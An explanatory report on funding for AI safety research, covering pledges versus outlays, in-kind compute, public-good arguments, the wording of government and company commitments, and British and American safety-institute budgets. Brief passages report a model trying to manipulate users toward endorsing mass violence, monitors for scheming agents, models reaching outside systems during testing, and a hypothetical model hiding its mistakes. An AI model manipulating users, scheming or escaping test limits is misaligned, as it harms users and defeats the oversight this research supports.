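# Funding for AI safety research: what governments and developers have promised, what they spend and what it pays for

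## What counts as funding for AI safety, and who provides it?

Funding for AI safety research is the money, computing power and staff time that governments, companies and donors put into lowering the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns general-purpose AI, systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that can write, program and carry out long tasks with little help. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable of these systems and are known as frontier developers. The risks include AI making it easier to carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and AI systems that stop obeying the people who run them. A mitigation measure is anything that makes such harm less likely or less severe, such as a training method or a filter.

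Governments discussed AI safety together at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and studies their risks, was one of the first of the state bodies generally known as AI safety institutes. Ministers, executives and donors have since announced a good deal of money, but the sums are hard to compare. They may cover different kinds of work, and one may already have been paid to a laboratory while another is only planned for 2030.

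### Evaluation, alignment and security

Evaluation means testing what a model can do, how it tends to behave and whether its protections hold. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, describes an example in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The non-profit FAR.AI built a test of whether models will try to talk people into harmful beliefs. It found that Google's Gemini would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although the model refused the same request when it was made directly. Fixing the fault was separate from the evaluation and fell to Google, which built its own manipulation tests after hearing from FAR.AI and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge also funds FAR.AI's further work, so it has an interest in presenting the results favourably.

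Alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Much of it is on new ways to train models. Some of it deals with models that might hide what they are doing, which researchers call scheming. Apollo Research, which studies scheming, has a grant to build "black box" monitors to detect it in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. These monitors judge an agent by what it writes and does, without looking at the model's inner workings. The grant is one of eleven in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded.

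Security means protecting models from theft and tampering, and protecting people from attacks carried out with AI. In one large effort, defenders used Claude to search widely used software for weaknesses before attackers could exploit them, and found more than 33,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). This work overlaps with resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI whatever the developers do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes as resilience a project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that translates old programs from the language C into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that attackers rely on.

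A single project can belong under two of these headings. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has a grant from the same fund as Apollo to evaluate the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer. In a typical test of this sort, researchers give an agent a practice network and see how far it can break in. This is evaluation because it measures what a model can do, but it is also security research because it aims to find out what attackers could soon do with such a model. The fund had asked for proposals on cybersecurity and, separately, on evaluating agents, and the Illinois project would suit either call. Anyone adding up spending by category has to choose one heading, split the grant or count it twice. Categories overlap within companies too, and Anthropic's page *Alignment* lists "evaluation and oversight" as part of its alignment team's work.

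The boundary of safety research is also unclear. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product, and the extent to which safety work improves a model's abilities is called its capability spillover. Anthropic has measured how much safety research contributes to its use of research compute, the processing capacity a developer uses for research and development rather than for serving customers. If work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability, The Indian Express reported in *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. A company that counted such work as safety could publish a higher figure for the same research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has a supplement on where to draw the line, because its plan for slowing AI depends on companies reporting safety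 and capability research separately.

### From pledge to outlay

A pledge is a public promise to provide resources. At that stage nobody has received anything, and often nobody has decided who will.

For a government, the next stage is the budget. The United States usually sets money aside for a purpose through a provision of law called an appropriation. Comparative Agendas Project's *Glossary of Budget Terms* adds that an appropriation may cover one financial year or several. GAO (2005), Congress's auditor, uses the wider term "budget authority" for legal permission to take on commitments that lead to payments now or later. An appropriation gives this permission but does not itself move money to a laboratory. An award is a decision to give a stated sum to a named recipient. An outlay is money paid out or, where the gift is computing power, compute used. Companies and foundations use internal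 budgets instead of appropriations, and outsiders seldom see them.

For example, suppose a government announces a three-year programme of alignment research in January 2026. Parliament approves the first part of the money in March. In July, twelve teams win grants, including a university group that will receive £600,000 over two years. Each team receives its grant in eight equal quarterly instalments, starting on 1 October.

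| Date in 2026 | Stage | Whole programme | The university's grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 January | Pledge | £30 million over three years | – |
| 25 March | Appropriation | £8 million | – |
| 10 July | Award | £8 million to twelve teams | £600,000 |
| 1 October | First outlay | £1 million | £75,000 |

On 31 December, the minister will put the programme's funding at £30 million, the official who runs the grants will put it at £8 million, and the finance ministry will have paid out £1 million. All three figures are correct. Parliament has yet to approve £22 million of the minister's figure, and a new government could drop it. Even the £1 million overstates how much research has happened if the university spent the autumn advertising for a researcher who starts in January.

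Announcements combine the stages of funding. In February 2026, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced new pledges to the Alignment Project, a fund led by the AI Security Institute, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In the same release, the department reported that £27 million was then available in total and announced the first awards, to 60 projects, with a second round to come. A reader could easily mistake the £27 million for the value of the 60 grants.

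### Cash, compute, access and shares

Support can also be in kind, meaning that it is given as compute, model access or staff time instead of money. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, the Alignment Project offers grants as well as access to computing infrastructure and mentoring by the institute's scientists.

Compute is the form of funding most easily mistaken for cash. In October 2026 NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years. The headline of CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* could be read as a promise of cash, and only the article's text makes clear that the gift is computing resources. Its value could be calculated from what the same hours would cost to rent or from what they cost NVIDIA to supply, which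 is likely to be less because the company profits from its chips. A laboratory also cannot use computing time to pay salaries. Compute is a poor measure of work that consists mostly of people thinking, a limit that Anthropic conceded for its own measurements, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Model access usually has no price. A US executive order of June 2026 directs the government to test frontier models for hacking ability before release, and Founders Pledge reports that developers are to give agencies up to 30 days of early access. Testers can't examine an unreleased model without the developer's consent, however much money they have, so access may be worth more to a project than its grant. Staff time is easier to price because it can be valued by salary, though salary is a poor guide to what a senior scientist's advice is worth to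 a new team.

Company shares are also hard to count as funding. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that has made one of the largest pledges in this field, holds shares in OpenAI. Their value changes with investors' opinion of the company, and a foundation generally has to sell some shares, or borrow against them, before it can pay a grant. The value of the holding roughly indicates how much the foundation could give one day, so adding it to a year's grants and the rental price of NVIDIA's processor hours would not produce a meaningful total.

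### Who pays, and why companies may pay too little

Four kinds of funder provide nearly all of this support. Governments run AI safety institutes and finance university research. Frontier developers pay for the salaries and compute used in their own safety research. Pooled funds collect money from several funders and choose projects through a single selection process. The AI Safety Fund pools money from developers and charitable donors, and the Alignment Project pools money from governments as well. Foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and rich individuals such as Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, give both directly and through pooled funds.

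Adding up funding figures can count the same money twice, because money passes from one funder to another. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* lists OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project as $7.5 million, while the British government's release lists it as £5.6 million. The government's £27 million figure already includes this gift.

The usual argument for having others besides developers pay for safety research, even though the risks come from developers' products, is that some of this research is a public good. One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. A published test or training method comes close to meeting this definition.

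Suppose a developer could invent a safer training method for £10 million. The method would save the developer £4 million in faults and lawsuits, save three rivals £4 million each once they copied it, and spare the public £20 million of harm. The benefits total £36 million, so the research is well worth doing. But the developer would lose £6 million, because it would pay the full cost and receive only £4 million of the benefits. A company that considers only its own finances would therefore not fund the research.

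The £20 million of public money matters even if rivals copy nothing because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as people whose likeness is used in fake intimate images. Companies have weaker reasons to prevent harm that is spread across many people, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. A developer that delays a model for more tests may also lose customers to one that does not.

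How far this argument applies depends on the research. Companies have their own reasons to pay for reliability and security, because a model that ignores instructions is a bad product and a developer suffers directly if its model is stolen. Bengio and colleagues note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run. A company can also keep a discovery secret and recover its costs through a better product, but then its rivals must pay to discover the same thing or go without. The argument is strongest for resilience and for tests that anyone can use, because whoever pays for them gets hardly any of the benefit.

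One objection is that developers also don't capture much of the benefit from their models, so by the same reasoning the world has too little AI. That may be true of how much AI companies build, but it doesn't settle whether they make that AI safe enough.

The argument also leaves open whether governments should fund the research directly. Bengio and colleagues also list tax credits, public purchasing, liability rules and insurance as ways to change what companies find worth paying for. Governments, like companies, may be tempted to let others pay, since a country can use tests and methods that another country financed. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) looks to climate change, nuclear safety and global health for lessons on that problem. International pooled funds are one response, because they let several countries share a cost that each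 would rather leave to the others.

### Timeline

- November 2023: Governments meet at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit.
- Late 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and charitable donors set up the AI Safety Fund.
- May 2024: Seoul hosts the second summit.
- Summer 2025: Britain's AI Security Institute announces the Alignment Project.
- 20 February 2026: The Alignment Project awards its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries.
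- 17 September 2026: Anthropic reports how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.
- 29 September 2026: Six AI companies and President Trump sign a voluntary safety accord, reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
- 14 October 2026: NVIDIA pledges five years of computing time to British safety and security research.

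## What do the public commitments oblige anyone to fund?

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have signed a series of joint texts on the safety of advanced AI. The main ones are the White House voluntary commitments, the Bletchley Declaration, two sets of promises from the Seoul summit (one by companies, one by governments), the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. None of them requires anyone to spend a specific sum of money, share of a budget or amount of compute on safety research. Only the EU Code is backed by law, and the resources it requires from companies are for testing and controlling their own models.

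### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the earliest of these texts in July 2023, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

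The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the companies' eight commitments in full. In one, companies undertake to "prioritize research" on risks to society, such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy. An explanatory line adds that they commit "generally" to advancing AI safety research. In the commitment on red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), they agree to advance research on how AI systems reach decisions and on making them harder to misuse. They also promise to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

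A company could keep any of these promises with very little money. If it has two people studying biased hiring tools, it is doing research on societal risks, and whether it "prioritizes" that research depends on what the research is compared with. The permitted subjects are so broad that a company could cite a research programme while doing very little about models that deceive their users. One of the eight commitments is to support developing frontier AI that could help with climate change, cancer and cyber threats, which largely means making models more capable.

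Other commitments require specific actions that cost money. For example, companies must offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses, or add AI systems to the bounty schemes they already run. Anyone can check whether a bounty scheme exists, but a prize fund of $1,000 would meet the wording as well as one of $10 million.

### What governments promised at Bletchley and Seoul

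Governments' commitments were even vaguer. At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU resolved "to support" an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to continue such research (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). A country already funding one university project could keep the second promise by continuing to fund it. The declaration sets no budget or deadline for the network.

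In Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU declared that they "support existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand safety institutes and research programmes. That is closer to praise for existing work than to a promise of more. An annex listed steps they "may" take together, such as exchanging test data and setting up shared technical resources. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU acknowledged a need to advance the science of AI safety. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three texts, which mention financial investment only in a passage about AI innovation.

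Britain and other countries have since paid for institutes and research out of their own budgets, but neither declaration set an amount or a duration, so they could have spent far less without breaking either one. Governments can also change priorities without breaking such promises, as the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has shown. In 2023 it produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers, with guidance on testing for biological threats and investing in cybersecurity. By 2025, according to Lawfare, its leaders had moved on to a statement on AI and prosperity that dealt almost entirely with benefits.

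### What companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen organisations made a separate set of promises in Seoul. The organisations included the large American developers, Zhipu AI of China, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Mistral of France. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, sets one firm deadline. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it will find and limit severe risks before the next summit, in France. Each also promised not to develop or release any model if it could not keep the risks below its own limits.

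The passages on resources are much weaker. Companies promised to "continually invest" in their ability to assess risks, set limits and stay within them, and to assign "sufficient resources" to the task. They also repeated the White House phrase about prioritising research on societal risks. Each company decides what is sufficient. It may also leave commercially sensitive information out of its public reports if the harm to the company from publishing would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. A developer could well argue that this exception covers its safety budget. Governments might still see the figure, because companies are supposed to share with trusted bodies what they cannot publish.

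### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing the Code of Practice or in some other way (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission says it concentrates its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code (*AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information, obtain access to models and have models recalled.

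Independent experts wrote the Code's provisions on resources, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Signatories must give the people who manage systemic risk the staff, money, information and computing power "appropriate" to the risk. Evaluation teams must have adequate staff, engineering support and enough compute to run long tests, repeat them and run several in parallel. They must also have enough time, which for most risks and methods means at least 20 business days. Signatories must also give outside evaluators adequate resources.

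"Appropriate" and "adequate" are vague, but a signatory must also describe the resources its evaluators had in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Suppose a company gave its team three days to test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and no compute to repeat a failed run. The AI Office could use the report to compare three days with twenty and ask for an explanation. No official has a comparable right under the White House or Seoul texts. The public sees less than the AI Office, because companies need only publish a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

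The Code's measures on resources concern each company's own models, so a signatory could meet them without paying for any research that other companies or scientists could use. In the chapter's preamble, signatories recognise that managing systemic risk merits "significant investment of time and resources" and that the Code should encourage them to advance the state of the art, but the preamble specifies no amount.

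Enforcement will also depend on how many people the regulator has. The experts who led the drafting wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, even though they expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

### The White House Accord of 2026

The most recent joint text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and NVIDIA signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, reported in Infosecurity Magazine, that their models had reached outside systems during testing.

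Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the document. It describes "four layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
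- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

The Accord sets aside no money or compute for safety research. It should still lead to some spending on evaluation and security, since a company needs staff to run the controls and has to pay an auditor. It could lead to research indirectly, because companies are supposed to fix the problems they find. But if an auditor discovered that a model was hiding its mistakes, the company could withdraw the model, add a filter or pay for years of research on honesty, and any of these might satisfy the Accord.

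In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments criticises the Accord's drafting. The law requires the committee's agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. Its lawyers would strike out the statement that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, because nobody can prove such a statement false. The official finds the word "will" only in a promise to meet regularly about standards. This is a little unfair, since the companies also say near the end that they "are committed" to the controls and audits, though they don't commit to any amount of either.

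The Accord's checks are also weak. It has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit (2026) pointed out. Companies do not have to publish audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and keep a bad report to itself. Trump has said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not say how it would work, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

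### Companies' own frameworks

Companies tend to leave themselves discretion in their safety frameworks, although each company writes its own and could make it far more specific than a joint text that rivals have to agree on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, reports that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. The frameworks mention research mainly where protections are missing. For the risk of losing control of an AI system, the companies mostly describe open research directions, not measures they are ready to use.

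Some of these documents now have legal force. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of good practice and uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB-53. A promise about research would probably carry more legal risk in the compliance framework than in the voluntary policy.

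A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A developer could be fined for spending 8 percent of its research compute on safety if it had promised 10 percent in its framework, while a competitor that had written nothing about research could spend 1 percent without being fined.

Anthropic also publishes an account of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026. On outside research, the company says it "may fund" third-party evaluations but gives no amount. It is more specific about other projects on the same page, such as a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation on health, education and economic mobility.

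| Text | Who is bound | Wording on research or resources | Amount or share | Deadline | What counts as safety work | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 companies, then 15 | "prioritize", "invest", "advancing" | None | None for research | No definition; examples run from bias to misuse | Nobody named |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU at the summit | "resolve to support", "continue" | None | None | Research on frontier AI safety | Nobody named |
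| Seoul government texts, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU; 27 and the EU for the ministers' text | "support", "acknowledge the need" | None | None for research | Examples such as testing and guidance | Nobody named |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 organisations, later more | "continually invest", "sufficient resources", "prioritize" | None | Framework due by the French summit; none for investment | Assessing and limiting severe risks | Companies report on themselves |
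| EU Code, safety chapter, 2025 | Companies that sign it | "appropriate" resources, "adequate" compute and staff | None; 20 business days as a guide for evaluations | Report due when a model goes on the market | Assessing and reducing systemic risk | EU AI Office |
| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 companies | "should implement" controls and audits | None | None | Monitoring, audits and board oversight; no research | Company teams, boards and outside auditors |
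| Anthropic's account of its commitments, 2026 | Anthropic | "may fund" outside evaluations | None for these evaluations | None | Third-party evaluations | Nobody named |

### Why such promises are hard to break

A promise to "invest" in safety is hard to break because it rules out almost nothing. A developer might spend $10 billion on research in one year, including $200 million on safety, then double its research budget to $20 billion the next year and cut safety to $50 million. Safety's share would fall from 2 percent to 0.25 percent, but the company would still have "continually invested" in safety, since it spent something in both years. It could say that it "prioritizes" safety if its safety team gets new chips first. It could also call $50 million "sufficient", because the company itself decides how much is enough.

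If the same company had promised to spend at least 2 percent of its research budget on safety each year, it would have had to spend $400 million in the second year. It would have fallen $350 million short, and that would be clear without any argument over what "prioritize" means.

Even a promise of a fixed share would need an agreed definition of safety research. It would also have to specify the total, or the company could measure the share against the compute it owned on a past date instead of what it uses now. Outsiders would need to see the accounts too. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent of its compute, which it made alone, did include a number, so people could at least ask whether OpenAI had kept it.

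Nobody could list the companies that have failed to "continually invest", but a promise to do a particular thing by a particular date is easier to check. At least sixteen organisations promised to publish a framework by the summit in France, and Stelling and colleagues counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. At least four had therefore not published one, even if some of them had stopped training frontier models.

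### The case for loose wording

The drafters had reason to leave numbers out, because in 2023 and 2024 it was hard to know which kinds of research would prove useful. The Seoul signatories stated that their approaches might change with the science, provided they explained the changes publicly. A company that had promised $50 million a year for one method might have to keep paying for it after a better one appeared. That risk is a good reason not to fix the subject of research years ahead, but a weaker reason not to fix a minimum total, since a company could decide each year how to spend it.

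Looser texts may also attract companies that would refuse stricter ones. Meta agreed to the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the Accord but declined to sign the EU Code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter and objected to the rest, especially on copyright, according to the blogger thezvi in *The Week in AI Governance*.

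But vague wording is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient to get companies to sign. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral accepted the Code, which is much more demanding than the Accord. They had an incentive to sign, because the AI Act applies to them either way. The Accord has only six corporate signatories despite its soft language. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

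The number of companies that sign a research promise also doesn't show whether it changed what any of them spend. Just Security objected to a different voluntary scheme, the June 2026 executive order on testing models before release, because it could not bind "the developer who would rather not be bound". The same is true of a research promise. Companies that already spend heavily on safety lose nothing by signing, and a company that wants to spend little can sign and keep spending little.

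The most persuasive defence of voluntary commitments is that they prepare the way for law. The Biden administration called its commitments a "bridge to government action". Tech Monitor (2024) reported that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, welcomed the Seoul commitments as an important step forward but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. The Accord's signatories also accept that turning its four layers into law may eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start".

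This defence holds for safety frameworks, but not yet for research money. Companies promised the frameworks in Seoul, and both the EU Code and California's SB-53 now rely on them. The EU Code also has rules on resources for evaluation, but the promises to prioritise research have not become a duty to spend a set amount on it. Lawmakers could build on the frameworks because these were definite documents that companies had already agreed to publish. A promise to prioritise research gives lawmakers much less to build on, and people who want companies to devote a fixed share of compute to safety have had to propose the figure themselves.

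### How well do companies score?

Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they recorded the passages they relied on, their reasoning and how the company could improve. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

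A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. So a good part of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what at least one rival has already agreed to do. The gap was largest in risk governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them. Combining the best practices in that area would score 75 percent, while the median company scored 20 percent.

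Some companies had also weakened their frameworks over time without a clear justification. A revision may be sensible, because the science changes, but outsiders can't judge whether it is without a record of what changed and why.

The low marks need careful interpretation. AI companies have had only a few years to develop these practices, and the study says that low scores may be natural in so young a field. Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, also co-wrote the earlier proposal on which the criteria build, so a company that manages risk well by some other method could lose marks. Scoring vague policies also takes judgement, and another team might well have given different marks.

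The greater limitation for the question of funding is that the study covers only written commitments. Its four parts are identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process, and none of them measures research spending. A company that scores 8 percent could spend far more on alignment research than one that scores 34 percent. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do, with 33 indicators in six areas, but it can't show how much a company spends if the company keeps its budget private.

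Public documents show whether a company has published a framework, whether it has weakened the wording and whether it runs a bounty scheme. Judging whether it has put "sufficient" resources into safety would require its internal accounts and some agreement on what "sufficient" means. Regulators may come to know more than the public. In Europe, the AI Office receives reports on the resources of evaluation teams. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies in August 2026 to settle confusion about the regulation of frontier models, but kept the resulting rulebook private. If those rules include any duty to pay for safety research, outsiders cannot check whether companies are fulfilling it.

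## How much do governments spend on safety institutes and research programmes?

Britain's AI Security Institute has the largest known budget of any government body devoted to AI safety, roughly £60 million to £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has about $10 million. The figures other governments have published for their institutes are much closer to the American budget than to the British one. Nearly all of these figures are budgets. Governments seldom publish what an institute actually spent, and the nearest available figure is usually the spending of its parent organisation.

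### Britain's AI Security Institute

The institute, part of Britain's science department (DSIT), has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models, according to the department's annual report for 2025–26 (DSIT, 2026). It also wrote Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, and has access agreements with the major frontier developers.

Much of the testing concerns hacking, chemistry and biology. The institute's first survey of trends found that models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025, according to the UK government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The trade association techUK (2025) says the institute also studies how AI might disrupt society or manipulate people's opinions.

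DSIT's research and development budget includes £240 million for the institute over the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. This is about 0.4 percent of the £58.5 billion that the department has for research over those years. Summaries of the institute's funding often give the £240 million total without the period. The commitment is firmer than a minister's promise because the government has written it into a spending settlement, but weaker than an appropriation because Parliament approves the department's money one year at a time.

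The AI Security Institute says on its website that its funding is £66 million per financial year. Four years at that rate would come to £264 million, £24 million more than the settlement provides. The £66 million may be the level before the settlement began, in which case the budget is falling by about 9 percent before inflation. Or the institute may receive some money from outside the research budget. Neither document shows which explanation is correct, so the best estimate of its annual funding is a range of £60 million to £66 million.

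The institute's budget evidently pays for much more than researchers. If each of the 100 technical staff cost £150,000 a year, including pension and taxes, together they would cost £15 million, about a quarter of the budget. The rest has to cover policy and operations staff, computing, contractors and grants. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, but it shares them with other researchers, so adding their value to its budget would be a serious mistake.

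The institute's actual spending is harder to find than its budget. DSIT breaks down its £15.5 billion of expenditure for 2025–26 by budget line and public body, in a chart with entries as small as £2 million, but the institute has no entry because it is part of the department. Its budget can't be taken as a measure of its spending, since departments can miss their budgets by a lot. The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) reports that DSIT spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25, about eleven times the institute's yearly budget, though this doesn't mean that the institute itself underspent.

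A flat budget may also buy less testing each year. The institute's survey found that the length of some hacking tasks that AI can complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. If that continued for the four years of the settlement, the length would double six times, from one hour to 64 hours, for example. Longer tasks take more compute and more expert time to design. AI can do some of the design work, which should reduce costs, but probably not by enough to offset a 64-fold increase in task length.

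### The American centre

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Most budget documents use the name CAISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department.

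NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows the change of mission, giving the centre's purpose as speeding up AI innovation and securing America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The centre's work has changed less than that wording suggests. CAISI tests models for hacking and for chemical and biological threats, as the British institute does. It also examines Chinese models and tracks AI progress in the United States and abroad.

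American figures are for fiscal years, which begin on 1 October of the previous calendar year. They are reported at several stages of the spending process. An obligation is a legal commitment to pay, such as a signed contract, and usually comes shortly before the outlay, which is the payment itself.

| Fiscal year | What the figure covers | Amount | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | All NIST work on AI | $51.0 million | Appropriation |
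| 2025 | All NIST work on AI | $38.2 million | Obligations |
| 2026 | All NIST work on AI | $56.0 million | Appropriation |
| 2026 | CAISI | Up to $10 million | Appropriation, with a ceiling |
| 2027 | All NIST work on AI | $73.0 million | President's request |
| 2027 | CAISI | $27 million | President's request |
| 2027 to 2029 | CAISI | $100 million a year | Proposed in a bill |

The statement that accompanied the 2026 appropriation, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*, gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and "up to" $10 million for CAISI, the part of the agency that tests frontier models. The minimum applies to NIST's AI work as a whole and CAISI has only a maximum, so NIST could have given the centre $3 million and still complied with both. Congress set the same $10 million ceiling in 2024, when the centre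 was still a safety institute, and has kept it through two changes of name.

NIST puts CAISI's existing base at $11 million. The think tank IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million, which it argues is far too little for the job, though IFP may be counting money from other parts of NIST or from earlier years. The centre is small on any of these figures. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts its allocation at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That comparison is accurate, because the British institute's £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project (about $1.34 to the pound), and one-eighth of that is about $10 million.

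### What the centre would do with more

The president's request for 2027 would more than double the centre's money, from $11 million to $27 million. The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, and AI is the only NIST programme that would get an increase. NIST's work on cybersecurity and privacy would lose $4.5 million.

Of the extra $16 million, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of new American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations of frontier models, with the stated aim of promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values". Of the same $16 million, NIST would spend about $5.1 million on pay and benefits for 34 new posts, $3.0 million on research contracts and $1.8 million on equipment. Most of the remainder would go on other services, communications and utilities.

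NIST has told Congress that with the increase it would publish eight reports on rapid tests of frontier models in 2027, rising to twelve a year from 2029. Without the increase, it would publish four in 2027 and five a year from 2029.

*NIST Budget Update*, a slide presentation by NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives a slightly different request, with CAISI's budget growing from $11 million to $28 million. The extra million is probably an allowance for inflation. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17.0 million from its 2026 level, but $0.9 million of that is a routine adjustment for pay and prices across all its AI work. Gates and Szakal seem to have attributed the full $17 million to CAISI.

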